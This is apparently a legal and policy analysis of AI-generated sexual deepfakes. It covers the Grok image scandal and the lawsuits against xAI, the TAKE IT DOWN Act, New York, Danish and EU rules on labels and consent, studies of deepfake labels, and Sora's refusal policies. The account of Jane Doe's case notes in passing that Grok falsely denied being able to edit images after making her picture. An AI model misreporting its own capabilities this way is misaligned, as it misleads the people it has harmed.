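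According to The New York Times' *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026), Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days. Based on its own review, the newspaper conservatively estimated that at least 41 percent, or 1.8 million, sexualised women.

The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days* (2026) reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, randomly sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok produced between 29 December and 8 January. With the help of AI, the non-profit's researchers classed 12,995 of these as sexualised images of men, women or children, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. This scales up to about 3 million sexualised images, of which some 23,000 seemed to show children.

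The sample was large, so the sampling error in the 3 million estimate is only about 30,000 in either direction. The estimate for children is less certain because it rests on about 100 sampled images. The researchers' definition of "sexualised" probably affects both totals more than sampling error does. Neither total separates out images made without consent, so both may include pictures of people who wanted them or who do not exist.

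On 8 January xAI limited image editing through Grok's replies on X to paying subscribers, though The Star reported that other users could still undress people in images. The complaint cites an estimate that Grok was making 1,500 sexual images an hour on 9 January. The Center's figures work out to about 11,400 an hour for the days before. If the two estimates are comparable, the limit may have reduced the number considerably.

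On 14 January, X announced a further restriction, this one against putting real people in revealing clothes, but Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reported that the separate Grok app still did so. Berger Montague's lawyers say the restriction applied only in some places and changed nothing in the United States. *Elon Musk's SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images* (Silverman, 2026) reports that by November the company, now called SpaceX Super Intelligence, was saying its safeguards were designed to refuse every request for explicit images of real people.

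### Jane Doe's eleven claims

Jane Doe posted a photograph of herself, fully clothed, on 2 January. The next morning she found that Grok had posted a version of her in a revealing bikini. She reported it several times a day, and X took it down on the third day, after more than 100 people had seen it. When she complained to Grok, it generated an apology and a denial that it could edit images. She missed about five hours of work without pay.

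She was disgusted at the thought of what the person who requested the picture was doing with it. She also had no control over who saved it or what they might ask Grok to do to her next. But some of her distress depended on what viewers might believe. Nothing on the picture marked it as fake, and she panicked that people would think she had taken it herself. She spent part of her lost time telling them that Grok had made it. Being forced into this denial is close to what Rini and Cohen call illocutionary harm.

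No survey shows what viewers believed, but her original photograph, the request and Grok's name appeared together in the thread, so anyone who saw them knew that Grok had altered the photograph. Someone who later received a saved copy would know much less about where the image came from.

Only one of her eleven claims, defamation, depends on how viewers understood the picture. That claim is also one of the weaker ones, because a court applying the reasonable-reader test would consider the thread as well as the image. The other ten concern defective products, negligence, public nuisance, emotional distress, privacy, unfair competition and commercial use of her likeness.

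To win her likeness claim, Doe has to connect the picture to xAI's business. She argues that Grok's ability to undress people in pictures sold subscriptions, at $8 to $300 a month. Casey Pitts, the judge in her case, accepted in Forrest's suit against Meta that a company might profit from a famous face because it holds people's attention. But Doe is not famous, and xAI can answer that Grok used her photograph to satisfy a stranger's request, not to advertise anything. If she wins, California's $750 minimum would be worth more to her than her lost wages, which would come to $100 at $20 an hour.

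The privacy claims are difficult for a different reason, because a bikini picture generated from a clothed photograph reveals nothing about Doe's body. xAI can therefore deny that it intruded on anything private, just as a critic of Benn can distinguish a deepfake from a hidden camera. Doe also relies on California's constitution, which she argues protects people from images that "force them to look a certain way", and that phrase describes what happened to her better than intrusion does.

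KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* reports that three more plaintiffs have joined her. One is a man who found two altered versions of a shirtless photo he posted. Another, who apparently does not use X, learned in February that police had arrested her father. She alleges that he used Grok to make sexual images from pictures of her as a child. Nobody shared those images on X. Until the arrest, she was in much the same position as the person in Öhman's private deepfake, though the charges against her father include distributing abuse material.

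xAI asked Pitts to move the case to Texas, where X's terms of service require users to sue, or to pause it during related criminal proceedings. It argued that three of the plaintiffs had accepted the terms by clicking "Got it". People who complain about the use of their face do not usually have a contract with whoever used it, but these plaintiffs were also X's customers. Pitts refused both requests on 28 September 2026, as Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reports. That ruling settled where and when the case would proceed, not whether xAI is liable.

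### Other lawsuits and the regulators

The same terms have caused more trouble for Ashley St. Clair, a conservative influencer and the mother of one of Musk's children. She sued xAI in New York in January over sexual images of her, some made from childhood photographs (Bloomberg Law's *Ashley St. Clair Sues Elon Musk's xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026)). xAI then sued her in Texas for breaking the terms by suing in New York (Law360's *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On*). In July a New York judge refused to delay the transfer of a case, apparently hers, to Texas (Mealey's *Federal Judge Won't Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok's Sexual Images* (2026)).

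Three Tennessee teenagers filed a class action in March. In their complaint, they emphasise that a viewer would think the videos were real, but they add that a child's features "will now forever be attached" to the abuse shown (Law360's *Grok Makes Child Abuse Images For XAI's Profit, Victims Say*). Their law firm, Lieff Cabraser, has since added two plaintiffs and a second defendant, Stability AI. The firm says Stability AI's freely available models underlie other "nudify" apps.

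Amani Al-Khatahtbeh, who founded the website MuslimGirl.com, sued on 18 November over an injury that hardly depends on anyone being deceived. Bot Mutiny's *Amani Al-Khatahtbeh Sues xAI and X Corp. Over Alleged Grok Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) quotes her complaint, which alleges that Grok removed her hijab and, in other images, put a racial slur on her forehead. Such a picture insults her even if nobody believes she posed with a slur on her face. She also says that when she reported the images, X hid them from her but left them visible to everyone else. That response treated her as a viewer who might find the images upsetting, although she was objecting to being depicted in them.

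xAI blames the users, who it says broke its rules and worked to get around its safeguards. In July it took one of them to court for the first time, accusing a man in South Carolina of making child sexual abuse material with Grok, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*.

Governments reacted quickly at first. Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans in January, and European regulators opened investigations. California's attorney general also opened an investigation in January, but Barmann (2026), in *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images*, had seen no update on it by 23 November, the day Virginia and Oregon sued.

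Oregon and Virginia both rely on consumer protection law, so they have to identify someone the companies misled. Oregon accuses the companies of promoting Grok and X as safe (Duncan, *Oregon Attorney General Rayfield and Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones Hold Grok*, 2026). Virginia describes the victims as the millions of Virginians with X accounts, who were misled by "false reassurances" about the safety of their images (Virginia Attorney General's Office, *Recent Press Releases*, 2026). Neither state argues that the images themselves fooled anyone. Baltimore has brought a similar case (GigaLaw, *Baltimore Sues xAI, Alleges Grok Chatbot Violates Consumer Protection Law*).

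This approach makes a suit harder to defeat with Section 230, because the suit is about the company's own promises rather than what users requested. But it leaves out a woman who has no X account and whose photograph someone else uploaded, because nobody promised her anything. Virginia wants $2,500 for each wilful violation, according to OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk's AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026). Ten thousand violations would cost $25 million, but the total depends on whether the court counts each image, each misled account holder or each misleading statement as a violation.

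Since 1 August 2026, Minnesota has banned AI technology that adds a realistic "intimate part" to a picture that did not show one, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI challenged the law on free-speech grounds. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* reports that on 4 September the judge refused to block the law, mainly because xAI had waited three months to sue, and that xAI has appealed. Delay also hurt Franson's challenge to the state's election deepfake law. Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026) is unsympathetic to xAI but says the nudification ban is too broadly drafted.

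### What counts as a digital forgery

A federal law on such images already existed when Grok began posting them. The president signed the *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) on 19 May 2025, according to NCMEC's *U.S. TAKE IT DOWN Act to have global impact*, and its criminal provisions took effect at once, according to *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (2025) on Eric Goldman's blog. The Act makes it a crime to knowingly publish a "digital forgery" of an adult online without that person's consent, if the publisher intends or causes harm, including psychological harm. This does not apply if the person voluntarily exposed what the image shows in a public or commercial setting, or if the image is a matter of public concern. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the person shown is a minor, for whom the Act requires a different kind of intent.

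A member of Congress quoted in Doe's complaint said that the Act made it illegal to "make, share, OR keep these images up", but the Act does not make it an offence to create one. It is also unclear who publishes a picture when a user requests it and Grok's account posts it. The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* notes that Congress did not define "knowingly" or "publish".

A digital forgery has to pass two tests. First, it must be intimate, which broadly means showing nudity, sexual fluids or sexually explicit conduct. Doe's bikini picture fails this test, and so does a picture edited only to remove a hijab. Second, a reasonable person viewing it "as a whole" must find it "indistinguishable from an authentic visual depiction" of the person.

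A man who posts a realistic AI nude of his neighbour with "AI-GENERATED" printed across it can argue that no reasonable person looking at the whole picture would take it for authentic, so it is not a forgery and he has committed no crime. A prosecutor could reply that the words do not change how the neighbour's body looks, and that anyone could print them on a real photograph. The phrase "as a whole" supports the man's argument, as does the courts' habit of reading ambiguous criminal laws in the defendant's favour. A caption beside the picture would help him less, because the test applies to the depiction, not the post around it. So Grok's name above an unmarked nude would probably not excuse anyone. But a face pasted crudely onto a mismatched body falls outside the offence, however much it humiliates the person depicted.

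The realism test fits badly with the rest of the Act, which also makes it a crime to publish a real intimate photograph without consent. People who see a real photograph are not deceived, so deception cannot be the injury Congress had in mind there. The harm requirement for fakes doesn't depend on anyone being fooled either. The test makes more sense as a way to keep the Act from criminalising cartoons and crude satire. That aim is reasonable given what happened to California's election laws, but Congress could have achieved it by requiring only that the picture look like a photograph.

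The law of England and Wales works roughly that way. It covers images, including computer-generated ones, that appear to be photographs or films of someone in an intimate state. Sharing one without consent became an offence in January 2024. Making one of an adult without consent, or asking someone else to make it, became an offence in February 2026. A label is no defence, because a labelled image can still look like a photograph. Unlike the American Act, the offence of making an image applies even if the maker never shows it to anyone.

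### The 48-hour removal duty

Since 19 May 2026, the TAKE IT DOWN Act has also required sites and apps that mainly host users' content to let people request the removal of intimate images of themselves published without their consent. The request must include a signature, contact details, enough information to find the image and a statement that the person believes in good faith that it was published without their consent. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image, and must make reasonable efforts to remove any identical copies it knows about.

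In this part of the Act, Congress wrote "intimate visual depiction", not "digital forgery". The Act defines a forgery as one kind of intimate visual depiction, so the broader term seems to include fakes that fail the realism test. The neighbour's labelled nude could then be legal to post but still have to be removed if she asks. The opposite reading is also possible. The same term appears in a 2022 law that lets people sue over intimate images, and NAAG, the association of state attorneys general, considers it unsettled whether that law covers digital forgeries. Platforms have little reason to dispute this, since the Act generally protects them when they remove an image in good faith, even if it turns out to be lawful.

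The table applies these rules to five AI-made pictures of an adult who has not consented.

| Picture | US crime of publishing a forgery | US removal within 48 hours | Law of England and Wales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic nude, posted without a label | Yes, if the other elements are present | Yes | An offence |
| The same nude with "AI-generated" printed across it | Doubtful | Probably | An offence |
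| Crude nude that nobody would think authentic | No | Arguable | An offence only if it looks like a photograph |
| Realistic picture in a bikini | No | No | Uncertain; underwear can count as intimate |
| Realistic nude that its maker keeps private | No | Nothing to remove | An offence to make it |

The removal duty is also less useful against Grok's images than against an ordinary upload. One of the plaintiffs in Doe's case found at least six altered images of herself in two days. If they had been nudes, she would probably have had to report each one, because a new picture made from the same photograph is not an identical copy. The separate Grok app may not be covered if it mainly generates pictures for its users and does not give them a forum.

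The FTC enforces the duty. A platform that fails to comply is treated as having broken a rule against unfair or deceptive practices, even if it deceived nobody and the person in the picture never used its service. This lets the agency seek civil penalties for a first offence. "Unfair" fits better than "deceptive", because the person shown suffers an injury she cannot reasonably avoid.

But the arrangement gives her little control. As NAAG notes, the Act does not expressly give her a right to sue. If a platform ignores her request, she has to hope that the FTC will act, and any penalty will go to the government.

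The Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act in January 2026, while the Grok images were still in the news. The bill would let people depicted in intimate forgeries sue those who knowingly share the images, and in some circumstances those who make them, for $150,000 without proving the size of their loss. The current bill does not require that a reasonable person be unable to tell the fake from an authentic image, so labelling it as fake would not defeat the claim. But many of the users who prompted Grok would be hard to identify or unable to pay.

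### What a label does for the person shown

If Grok had printed "AI-generated" across the bikini picture of Jane Doe, she would have had less reason to fear that her colleagues would think she had posed for it, and would have needed to spend less of her working day telling people she had not. But the stranger who requested the picture would still have had it, and she would still have had no say in what he did with it. A label would not have helped Al-Khatahtbeh, because viewers could already tell that the slur was not really on her forehead.

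Even Doe's benefit might not have lasted. She fears that the picture will turn up again where viewers cannot tell that it is fake, and someone could easily crop out a visible label. Labels can also help the person who posts the image. Under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a man who posts a fake nude of his neighbour has a better defence if he labels it, although she is just as exposed.

In January, 35 attorneys general demanded, among other things, that xAI let every X user decide whether Grok can edit their content, according to the D.C. Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood of Nonconsensual, Sexually Explicit*). That setting would have let Doe refuse before the picture was made. It would not protect people without an account, and someone determined to make a sexualised image of her could still save her photograph and upload it as their own.

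## Consent or labels: New York's two laws, Denmark's and the EU's

On 11 December 2025 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed two laws about computer-made performers. One requires advertisers to tell viewers when a person in an advertisement is synthetic. The other requires anyone who uses a realistic digital copy of a dead performer to get permission from the heirs, and a label no longer exempts them. The EU's AI Act likewise requires businesses to label the deepfakes they publish, while a bill in Denmark would give people control over realistic imitations of themselves.

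Both kinds of law are becoming more common. Abbas and colleagues found growth in remedies for victims since 2023, as well as more new rules on provenance, meaning where content came from. A right of consent mainly helps the person shown and a label mainly helps the viewer, so a country that adopts only one may leave the other party unprotected.

### What New York requires

The disclosure law, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), covers only invented people. It defines a synthetic performer as a digital creation meant to look like a human performer "who is not recognizable as any identifiable natural performer". A business that makes an advertisement and knows it contains such a performer must disclose this conspicuously. Croke Fairchild's *New York’s Synthetic Performer Disclosure Law is Now in Effect* (2026) points out that the duty depends on the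 performer's presence, not on whether the advertisement misleads anyone. An advertiser therefore cannot defend itself by showing that every viewer realized the performer was synthetic.

The sponsors still justified the law by its effect on viewers, writing that synthetic performers shown without notice "undermine one's ability to accurately distill fact from fiction", according to the law firm MSK. But McDermott's *New York's synthetic performer disclosure law* notes that the law does not expressly let anyone sue, so enforcement will probably fall to the state attorney general. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one. If a retailer ran 20 unlabelled advertisements and each counted as a separate violation, it would owe $96,000, which could easily be less than the cost of hiring models.

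The other law changes a 2020 statute on the use of dead performers. Under the old version, heirs could win only if a digital replica was so realistic that a reasonable observer would take it for the performer, and if its use was likely to make the public think the heirs had approved. A film studio could escape liability with a conspicuous disclaimer in the credits and in any advertisement showing the replica. The heirs' claim therefore depended on what the audience would probably believe, much as Eddie Irvine's passing-off claim did.

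The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the civil rights law* (2025) struck out both tests and the disclaimer defence. A replica now only has to be highly realistic and readily identifiable as the performer. The heirs must show that the user knew it was a replica and that the right holder had not authorised it. If a studio puts a replica of a dead actor in a new thriller and admits in the credits that nobody gave permission, the heirs can now sue, whereas under the old wording the credits would have defeated their claim.

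| | Synthetic-performer law | Digital-replica law |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | Disclose the performer conspicuously in the advertisement | Get consent from the heirs or whoever owns the rights |
| Performers covered | Invented ones | Real ones who lived in New York when they died |
| Main beneficiary | Viewers | The right holder |
| Who enforces it | Probably the attorney general | The right holder, by suing |
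| Penalty | $1,000, then $5,000 | The claimant's loss or $2,000, whichever is greater, plus the user's remaining profits and possibly punitive damages |
| Main exceptions | Audio advertisements; AI translation of a human performer; advertisements for films, games and similar works that use the performer in the same way | Parody, satire, criticism and news; documentaries and biographical works with some fictionalisation; incidental uses |
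| In force since | 9 June 2026 | 11 December 2025 |

The laws barely overlap, because they define a replica as recognisable and a synthetic performer as unrecognisable. If the heirs of a famous actor agree to an advertisement, neither law requires the advertiser to tell viewers that a computer made the performance. This is odd for two laws from the same sponsor, since viewers are more likely to be misled by a face they know than by one they have never seen.

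Rothman (2026) argues in *Reframing Deepfakes* that the regulation of every deepfake should depend on two questions: whether the person depicted authorised it, and whether it deceives the public into thinking it is an authentic recording. In Rothman's view, a deepfake that is authorised and deceives nobody should generally be legal, but an authorised deepfake that deceives people should still be regulated, as should an invented performer whom viewers take for a real one. The replica law addresses only the first question, and the disclosure law roughly addresses the second.

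It is harder to explain whom the replica law protects when the disclaimer is clear. The audience knows the truth, and as Rothman points out, the dead cannot suffer personal injuries. The law could still spare the family distress, preserve income for the heirs, and protect living performers' interest in what happens to their likenesses after they die. A disclaimer in the credits would not much comfort an actor who would hate to appear posthumously in a horror film. That is a reasonable case for requiring consent, though it supports the performer's own wishes better than an heir's right to sell the likeness.

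### Denmark's bill and the risk of a label defeating it

Denmark's political parties agreed in June 2025 to add two protections to the copyright act, one for everyone's personal characteristics and another for artists' performances, according to the Danish Ministry of Culture. The start date has slipped repeatedly. COMMUNIA (2026), an association that campaigns for the public domain, gave the expected date as 31 March 2026, and IP Helpdesk (2026), an EU advice service, later gave it as 1 July. The culture minister, Zenia Stampe, did not introduce the bill until 8 October and hoped it would take effect at New Year, B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026) reported. The protections were still not in force at the start of December 2026.

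Stampe gives reasons to protect both the audience and the person depicted. She worries about misinformation, and mentions a politician whose likeness appeared in hundreds of fake posts about Greenland. She also describes seeing a video someone made from a picture on her profile. She said it might have ended with the word "satire" or appeared on a satirical page, but she still found it a serious intrusion to see her own face and body manipulated, and a label does not address that complaint.

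Denmark's bill would make it unlawful to share a realistic digital imitation without consent. The draft protected people for 50 years after death, according to EPRS (2026), the European Parliament's research service. The bill's main practical aim is to get platforms to remove imitations quickly. *Denmark takes a stand against deepfakes*, by the law firm Lindahl, explains that under the earlier draft a court could order removal and artists could claim compensation, but nobody would face criminal charges. Stones Law, another firm, writes that the general protection does not include its own right to compensation, so an ordinary person would have to rely on Denmark's general civil rules. Danish regulators and the European Commission could fine platforms that failed to act.

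Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires anyone who uses AI to make a deepfake to disclose clearly that the content is artificial, no later than the viewer's first exposure to it. People using AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes, such as a teenager making jokes for friends, are exempt. For evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works, the disclosure can be discreet enough not to spoil the work, unlike the screen-filling disclaimers that contributed to the failure of California's election law. National authorities can impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

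A different part of Article 50 requires makers of AI systems to put machine-readable marks in what their systems generate. In November 2025 the Commission proposed giving makers of systems already on the market more time to do this, but it did not propose delaying the duty to tell viewers.

The AI Act could weaken the protection in Denmark's draft, which covered people only where an imitation was likely to be confused with the real person. In February 2026, COMMUNIA reports, the Commission warned that a label required by Article 50 might remove that confusion, and the protection with it. A company could clone a Danish singer without permission, attach the label that EU law requires to inform the audience, and then use it as a defence against the singer by arguing that nobody could mistake the clone for the real person.

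New York fixed the same problem in its replica law by deleting the deception test. Denmark could also keep a realism test but apply it only to the imitation, ignoring any words around or on top of it. If the October bill still requires that an imitation cause confusion even when its label is taken into account, it will not protect people with complaints like Stampe's.

### What experiments show about labels

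Label laws assume that people who read a label will change their minds. In 2025, Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues tested this in two experiments, showing 7,579 Americans in total social media posts with misleading AI-generated images. Some posts had a label saying how the image was made, others had a label warning that it might mislead, and a comparison group saw no label. Every label reduced belief in the post's claim. But labels that only disclosed the use of AI had little effect on whether people said they would engage with the post, for example by sharing it.

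Labels had much less effect in an experiment on written arguments that Isabel Gallegos and colleagues reported the same year. They gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. They told some participants that an AI had written it and others that a human expert had, and gave the rest no label. The messages moved opinions by about 9.7 percentage points on average. Among participants who saw a label, 94.6% believed it, yet the labels had no significant effect on how far people changed their views. An argument can be just as good whoever wrote it, so this result is less worrying than it may seem.

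A video is different because it persuades by seeming to show something that happened. Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky (2026) ran three experiments, with several hundred participants in total, in which people watched a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or other misconduct. The researchers first warned some participants that the video was fake. The warnings helped, but many people still used the confession to judge the person's guilt, including people who said they believed the warning. This supports Keith Harris's argument that a fake can lower viewers' opinion of its subject even when they know it isn't real.

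These studies suggest that a label partly protects the audience but does less for the person depicted, whose reputation may suffer anyway. Labels probably work better in experiments than elsewhere, because participants are paying attention. Outside an experiment, a label can scroll out of sight, as the notice in Bue's chat with Billie did. None of the three studies tested an advertisement. A viewer who learns that a singer did not really praise a pair of shoes may still buy the shoes because the song was appealing.

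### Consent that someone else can give

If labels are not enough, the natural alternative is to let people refuse to be replicated. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, protects a person's voice as well as their name and likeness, and makes liability for a replica depend on whether it was authorised, not whether it deceived anyone. The NO FAKES bill would create a similar right across the United States, and it expressly rules out a disclaimer as a defence. Its sponsors introduced it in both houses of Congress in April 2025, and Rothman still described it as a proposal in 2026.

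Rothman mainly objects that both measures let someone other than the person depicted consent. Tennessee's statute calls rights in a person's name, photograph, voice and likeness "freely assignable", and lets companies with recording contracts enforce an artist's rights. NO FAKES would allow licences of up to ten years, with limits that Rothman considers too weak. If a young singer signs such a licence to get a record deal, then for years a replica of her could perform songs she has never heard. Rothman calls the result a "deceptively-authorized" deepfake, because it is formally lawful although the person shown never agreed to that particular use.

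A dispute in New York shows how consent to one use of a voice can be stretched to cover others. Lovo paid two voice actors for recordings that it said were for "research purposes only". The actors say it then cloned their voices and sold them to customers as authorised. In 2025 a federal judge let their claims under New York's publicity and privacy law proceed. Broader wording in the original agreement would have made those claims much harder to bring. Copyright can further weaken a performer's control, because whoever owns a recording may be free to reuse it in new works without asking the performer again.

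Children are at particular risk because a parent could license a child's replica and keep the money. NO FAKES would require a court to review licences for minors, which is more protection than most proposals offer. But Rothman points out that replicas made during the licence's term could remain in use after it expired, and that a representative could keep approving new uses after the child turned eighteen.

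Many performers want to sell this kind of work, so banning all licences would be a poor solution. Snoop Dogg and Gwyneth Paltrow, for example, have licensed voice clones to Speechify, an app that reads text aloud. A better rule would require the living person to approve each use, or at least each kind of use, and would let them withdraw. For the dead, the law could follow any known wishes, a possibility Rothman also raises. New York's replica law instead treats the right as ordinary property that heirs can sell in whole or in part, so a company the performer never met could end up deciding which uses to allow.

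The same worry has arisen in Denmark, where an October question in the Parliament's *Kulturudvalget (KUU) Alm. del* (2025) cites the copyright scholar Bernt Hugenholtz, who thinks copyright is the wrong legal framework for deepfakes. Copyright traditionally encourages people to share creative work in return for payment, whereas Denmark wants to stop people sharing imitations. Someone who objects to a fake of their own body usually wants it removed, but a right designed for licensing is better suited to people who want to be paid for its use.

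### Satire and removal without a judge

Each of these consent laws has to allow people to mock the powerful without asking. New York exempts parody and satire from the replica law, and NO FAKES has a similar exception. Denmark's draft also exempted caricature, pastiche and criticism of those in power, but the exception did not cover misinformation that could seriously endanger other people's rights or essential interests. Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026) describes a similar limit in the October bill.

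That limit makes a law about the person depicted depend partly on the audience. Suppose a satirist makes a realistic video in which a Danish minister announces that tap water is poisonous. The minister's right to have it removed might depend on whether viewers are likely to panic, even though the video uses the minister's face in the same way in either case. The limit is sensible as a safety measure, but it has little to do with anyone's right to their own body.

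Stampe says the courts will decide what counts as satire, and admits that drawing the line will be difficult. In practice a platform will usually decide first, after receiving a complaint. It can be fined for leaving up an unlawful imitation, but faces little or no penalty for deleting a lawful joke. The uploader can appeal under EU rules, but by then the politician being mocked may no longer be in the news. According to COMMUNIA, the Commission also warned that the draft would in effect make platforms filter uploads for realistic imitations of performances. Filtering software can recognise a singer's voice, but it cannot reliably detect satire.

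The American measures rely on notice too. Under New York's replica law, a service that displays or sells works containing replicas is generally exempt until the right holder notifies it in good faith. It must then remove the work as soon as is technically and practically feasible, or lose the exemption. NO FAKES would also protect platforms that remove replicas after a complaint. Both resemble the 48-hour rule for intimate images, but the risk of wrongly removing a work is greater, because people have good reasons to imitate a politician or a dead rock star far more often than to publish a sexual fake of a stranger.

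Requiring a court order before every removal would protect satire but would make the right useless to most people, who cannot afford a lawsuit over a video that will spread within hours. A fairer compromise would be to remove advertisements and other plainly commercial uses quickly, and to let the uploader respond before a platform removes anything that claims to be commentary.

### A dead singer advertises shoes

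Suppose a shoe company makes a realistic AI video of a singer who died five years ago, dancing in its new trainers and recommending them. The video is prominently labelled "AI-generated", and the company knows that the singer's heirs have not agreed to it. She lived in New York when she died. For simplicity, suppose also that each law reaches both her and the company. The table shows how each rule would apply to this video and to three versions that each change one fact, as if the Danish and NO FAKES bills were already law.

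| Rule | Labelled, no consent | Label removed | Heirs consent | Singer invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York replica law | Breached | Breached | Satisfied | Does not apply |
| New York disclosure law | Does not apply | Does not apply | Does not apply | Satisfied by the label |
| Danish bill | Breached, unless the label defeats the claim | Breached | Satisfied | Does not apply |
| Article 50 label | Satisfied | Breached | Satisfied | May not apply; satisfied if it does |
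| ELVIS Act | Breached | Breached | Satisfied | Does not apply |
| NO FAKES bill | Breached | Breached | Satisfied | Does not apply |

In New York the heirs would win even without the 2025 amendment. Since 2020, the statute's separate rule for advertising has required consent to use a dead person's commercially valuable voice or likeness to sell goods, whatever the audience believes. The amendment matters more if the company puts the singer in a film or a new song.

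Removing the label changes little for the heirs, but it gives the audience grounds for complaint. The company breaches Article 50, and in the United States the FTC could argue that the video misleads shoppers about who endorses the shoes. New York's disclosure law still does not apply, because viewers can recognise the singer.

If the heirs consent and the company keeps the label, it complies with every rule in the table. If it then removes the label, it breaks only Article 50. An American regulator would have to rely on the general law of deception and show that the missing information mattered to buyers. That might be difficult if most of them knew that the singer had died before the shoes existed.

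The last column assumes that the singer is invented. Nobody can give or refuse consent for her, so New York requires only a label. Article 50 may require less. The AI Act defines deepfakes by their resemblance to "existing" people, objects, places or events, and an invented singer on a blank background arguably resembles none of these. The maker of the AI system would still have to include the machine-readable mark, but most viewers would never see it.

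Suppose the heirs would have charged $50,000, and the video brought in $300,000 in sales with $220,000 in provable costs. The heirs could recover up to $130,000, made up of their $50,000 fee and $80,000 in profits, before any punitive damages. By contrast, an unlabelled advertisement with an invented singer would cost the company $1,000 for a first violation.

That gives the company a reason to alter the singer's face and voice until she is just short of recognisable, much as the scammers did with Maurice Sholas's face. Her fans might still notice the resemblance while other viewers see a stranger. A court would have to decide whether the video showed a replica of the singer, which would require her heirs' consent, or an invented person, which would require only a label.

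## Whose harm a refusal rule prevents: OpenAI's Sora and written model policies

Laws on consent and labels mostly apply once someone has made a fake. The company whose model would make it can act earlier by declining the request. Its refusal policy, the rules for which requests a model or product declines, must address the same two complaints. OpenAI's video app Sora, which ran from September 2025 to April 2026, had rules for both. Within three weeks of its launch, Martin Luther King's family, the actor Bryan Cranston and a team of researchers had exposed gaps in them.

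### Sora's rules, sorted by whom they protected

Sora 2, the model behind the app, turned a short written description into a realistic video with sound. People who wanted to appear in videos filmed themselves from several angles and recorded their voices. Under the rules in OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025), they decided who could use the resulting likeness, which OpenAI first called a cameo and later a character, and could withdraw permission at any time. They could also see and delete any video that included their likeness, even another user's unshared draft. This meant they could discover a private fake of themselves, which the depicted person in Öhman's thought experiment can never do.

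OpenAI tried to block videos of living public figures unless they had opted in. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), the safety document published with the model, describes a similar block on all other real people. At first, users could depict dead celebrities without anyone's permission. To protect viewers, OpenAI banned impersonation, scams and fraud, put a moving watermark on videos, and embedded C2PA metadata, an industry-standard record of a file's origin that software can read.

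| Rule at launch | Whom it mainly protected | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Opt-in for a living person's face and voice | The depicted person | The software has to recognise the person |
| Block on living public figures | The depicted person, and viewers whom a fake leader might mislead | No use against invented people |
| No general block on the dead | Neither | Families had to find the videos and complain |
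| No music imitating living artists | The artist | Did not mention dead artists |
| Ban on impersonation, scams and fraud | The audience | A request rarely reveals its purpose |
| Visible watermark | The audience, and to some extent the depicted person | Viewers can miss it and users can remove it |
| C2PA metadata | The audience | Helps only if someone, or some app, checks it |
| OpenAI's internal search tools for tracing videos | The audience, indirectly | Viewers could not use them |

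OpenAI had a much better way of enforcing the rules for depicted people than the rules against misleading viewers. Software can check whether someone has recorded a character and whom they have allowed to use it, but no such record shows whether a video will mislead anyone. OpenAI conceded in the system card that some deceptive content is "highly contextual and not easily detectable by classifiers", the programs that screen requests and outputs. It offered the watermark and metadata as a partial remedy.

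Even some of Sora's protection against fraud applied only to videos of real people. The system card describes extra classifiers for these videos, some meant to catch material scammers could use. A video of an invented doctor would not have triggered those classifiers, though it still had to pass Sora's general filters.

OpenAI later relaxed the consent rule so that the depicted person no longer had to give consent directly. Under the last version, *Creating with Sora safely* (2026), users could animate photographs of friends and relatives after attesting that the people in them had agreed. To compensate, OpenAI applied stricter filters to these videos than to those made with characters and promised a watermark on every one that users shared. People with characters of their own could now also restrict embarrassing scenes and major changes to their appearance. Viewers may have lost some protection,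 since OpenAI had promised at launch to put a visible watermark on all videos and now promised it on "many".

### Martin Luther King, Bryan Cranston and Jake Paul

Users soon made videos of King stealing from a grocery store, speeding away from the police and saying racist things, according to NPR's *OpenAI blocks MLK Jr. videos on Sora after ‘disrespectful depictions’*. Few viewers can have believed that King, who died in 1968, had done any of this. His daughter Bernice King objected to how the videos portrayed him. *OpenAI pauses AI-generated deepfakes of Martin Luther King Jr. on Sora 2* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) quotes a post in which she wrote that many of the videos "never rose to the level of free speech" and "were foolishness".

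On 16 October 2025, OpenAI and King's estate announced that OpenAI had paused videos of him at the estate's request. OpenAI saw "strong free speech interests" in depicting historical figures but said that public figures and their families should ultimately have control. Representatives of other dead people could ask for the same treatment. Quiroz-Gutierrez noted that it was unclear how OpenAI would distinguish a public figure from a historical one.

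OpenAI had a separate rule for public figures who had died recently, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Tightens Sora Rules on Dead-Celeb Clips*. The distinction makes some sense because the recently dead are more likely to have close relatives whom a fake would hurt, but King's daughter was still distressed 57 years after his death.

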